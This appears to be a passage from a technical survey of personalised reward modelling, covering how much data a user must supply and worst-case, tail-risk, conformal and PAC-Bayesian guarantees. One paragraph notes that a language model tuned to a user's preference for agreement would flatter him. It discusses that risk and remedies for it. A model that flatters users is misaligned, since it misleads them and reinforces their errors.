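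Suppose a user gives ten answers a month, and having only $m'$ answers causes a loss of $0.4/\sqrt{m'}$, roughly as in Barreto and colleagues' simulation. Suppose also that using the last $T$ months of answers adds $0.01T$ to the loss, because older answers no longer fit the user's preferences. The total loss is then 0.14 with one month of answers, 0.10 with three and a half months, and 0.16 with a year. Waiting longer can't bring the loss below 0.10, even though the fitting term in the theorems keeps falling.

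PAL-B lets a user's ideal vary with the prompt, so tastes that depend on the situation are easier to handle when the prompt reveals the situation. If the prompt doesn't mention that the user is late for a train, for example, PAL-B can't learn that the user prefers short answers at such times.

### Choices that are bad for the person

A user may always prefer the response that agrees with him, even when he is wrong. A model that learns this predicts all his choices and has zero risk, but a language model tuned to that reward would flatter him. *One Adapts to Any* raises a similar concern, that personalised rewards could reinforce users' biases and narrow the range of views they encounter. It also concedes that accuracy in predicting preferences doesn't directly measure whether responses are useful.

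A reward-feature model allows a partial remedy. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed qualities such as factuality and safety. The company could then fix the weight on factuality instead of fitting it to the user's choices. It would have to accept worse predictions of some choices and decide how to weigh factuality against the user's wishes.

Alternatively, the company could ask users the next day which of two pieces of advice turned out better. The same bounds would apply to these considered judgements, because the proofs don't depend on what the label records. However, the answers would take longer to collect, so there would be fewer per user.

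### Training for the worst-served users

Average loss can hide poor results for some users, so an obvious remedy is to train on a different objective. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, learn a starting point for adaptation, as Meta Reward Modeling does, but choose it to minimise the loss on the worst training task. Each of their tasks is a collection of similar learning problems. For preferences, a task could be a country, and each learning problem could be a user in that country.

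Their guarantee covers any new group made up of users from the old groups, in any proportions. The average loss in the new group is at most the worst group's training loss plus an estimation error. With ten countries, 1,000 users from each and losses between 0 and 1, the confidence part of that error is 0.05 at $\delta=0.05$, and the error also includes a complexity term. The guarantee addresses population shift when the groups are known, but it doesn't protect individuals. If each of 1,000 users counts as a separate group with a single learning problem, the confidence part is 2.2, which exceeds the maximum loss of 1, so the bound is vacuous.

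In one experiment, a network had to fit a sine curve from five points. It was trained on 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, then tested across the whole range of difficulty. Training for the worst case lowered the largest error on any test task from 3.89 to 2.82 and raised the average error only from 1.02 to 1.09.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, cite these experiments to argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much average performance, but the results are mixed. Collins and colleagues also trained a model to recognise handwritten characters from a single example of each of 20 characters. Worst-case training lowered average accuracy, weighted as in training, from 99.2% to 92.2% on the training alphabets. But on new alphabets, it raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 74.3% and accuracy on the worst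 alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4%. The ordinary method had concentrated on a few large alphabets, which were a poor guide to the new ones.

A compromise is to minimise the average loss of the worst-served share of users. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, do this with a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk. If $\ell$ is a user's loss after adaptation, the measure is

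$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\xi}\;\Big\{\xi+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-\xi,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\xi$ is the loss that separates the worst-served fraction $1-\alpha$ of users from the rest. Suppose 80% of users have a loss of 0.1, 10% have 0.3 and 10% have 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.16. For $\alpha=0.8$ the measure is 0.4, the average over the worst fifth, and for $\alpha=0.9$ it is 0.5. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary average, and values close to 1 approach the worst case. At each training step, the algorithm estimates $\xi$ from a batch of tasks and then learns only from the tasks whose loss is above $\xi$.

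A low tail risk also limits average risk when the population shifts. A model with a tail risk of 0.3 at $\alpha=0.9$ has an average risk of at most 0.3 in any population where no kind of user is more than ten times as common as among the recruits. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) presents tail-risk and worst-group training as two ways to handle shifted tasks.

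Tail risk is harder to estimate than the ordinary average from the same number of users. For a fixed model and 1,000 users, Hoeffding's inequality puts the ordinary average at most 0.04 above its measured value, with 95% confidence. For the tail risk at $\alpha=0.9$, the margin can be ten times as large, because only about 100 of the users provide information about the tail. Lv and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for tail risk, but tail risk is still an average over the worst-served users, and Ana could be the worst served of them.

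Meta Reward Modeling applies a softer version of this idea by giving extra weight to badly predicted users. On unseen PRISM users, this weighting raised accuracy for the worst 10% from 37.2% to 37.9%, a gain about as large as the standard deviation across random splits. Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points, so the weighting helped the worst-served users only slightly more than the average user.

When training focused on the hardest 10% of users in each batch instead of the hardest 50%, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served users. The likely reason is that high loss has several causes. Extra training can help the representation capture an unusual taste, but it can't make an inconsistent person predictable, so focusing on such people fits the model to noise.

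### Guarantees for most users

A different kind of guarantee allows the model to abstain. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) builds on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the true one. For a comparison between two responses, the set would be the first response, the second, or both, where "both" means that the model is too uncertain to choose one.

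Earlier conformal methods for new tasks guaranteed coverage only on average across those tasks. Park, Lee and colleagues consider each new user paired with the answers that user happens to give. They guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, that for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of these pairs the prediction set misses the true answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.

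The method needs calibration users who took no part in training. For each of them, it fits the weights to a few of their answers and then finds the level of caution at which the sets reach the target on their other answers. It then picks a level that is enough for nearly all the calibration users and applies it to every newcomer. Each newcomer provides only the usual adaptation answers.

In the paper's tests on images, text and health surveys, with $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.1$, the sets met the target, but a method with only an average guarantee didn't. The tests used 250 to 500 calibration tasks with at least 2,500 labelled examples each, far more than any preference dataset has per person. The theoretical minimum for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, with $\delta=0.05$, is much lower, at 59 calibration users with 29 comparisons each, in addition to the comparisons used for adaptation. Reddit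 TLDR still has too few workers to meet this minimum, and PRISM probably has too few comparisons per user.

For human preferences, the sets would also often be uninformative. If a model is right in 65% of cases and its more reliable predictions can't be identified, it can pick a single response in at most 29% of comparisons while keeping errors to 10% of all comparisons. A company might still find the sets useful, since it could show the user both responses whenever the set contains both. The guarantee also doesn't cover one user in ten, and it again assumes that new users come from the same population as the calibration users.

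### Certifying one person's predictions

A guarantee for Ana herself has to come from Ana's own answers. PAC-Bayesian bounds provide one that uses the same answers for fitting and for certification. The company first turns what it learned from earlier users into a prior, a probability distribution over personal weights. Ana's $m'$ answers then change it into a new distribution. For weights drawn at random from the new distribution, and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

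$$\text{risk}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln\big(2\sqrt{m'}/\delta\big)}{2m'}}.$$

The term KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the prior. If it is 1, the margin at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.39 with 20 answers and 0.19 with 100. For a user with unusual tastes it might be 10, which makes the margin 0.28 with 100 answers. People who resemble earlier users therefore get tighter guarantees. But the bound is valid for anyone, even if the earlier users came from a different population, because the prior doesn't have to be right. Riou and Alquier's bounds for learning the prior itself again apply to an average over tasks.

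A simpler method is to hold back some of Ana's comparisons, fit the weights to the others, and count the mistakes on those held back. For $n$ held-back comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than 0.1:

$$2e^{-2n(0.1)^2}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 184.4.$$

The company therefore needs 185 held-back comparisons from one user. If it wants only an upper limit on the error, 150 are enough. Other numbers give these margins at 95% confidence:

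| Held-back comparisons | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 185 | 0.10 |
| 738 | 0.05 |

An exact binomial calculation needs fewer comparisons than Hoeffding's inequality, reaching a margin of 0.1 with a little over 100. That is still more than most users will answer, and none of these answers help to fit the weights. The 95% confidence also applies to each user separately. If the company checks 1,000 users, up to 50 of the intervals could be wrong on average, and having 95% confidence that all of them hold takes 530 comparisons from each user.

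The check needs almost none of the assumptions behind the learning-to-learn theorems. It works however the company trained the representation, wherever it recruited its users, and whether or not the model class suits Ana. But the held-back comparisons must not have been used in fitting, and they must resemble the ones Ana will face later. Ben's short responses would easily pass the check.

Often the company only has to decide whether Ana's personal weights beat the single reward. This needs fewer answers, because only the comparisons on which the two models disagree matter. But suppose they disagree on 4 of 20 held-back comparisons and the personal weights are right on all four. If the two models were equally good, this would still happen 6% of the time. With so little evidence, it is safer to keep her weights close to the average.

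The assistant can also collect comparisons during normal use by occasionally showing two responses and recording which one the user picks. The responses come from the current language model, so the comparisons reveal problems that tuning has introduced. At ten a month, however, collecting 185 takes a year and a half, and Ana's tastes may have changed by then.
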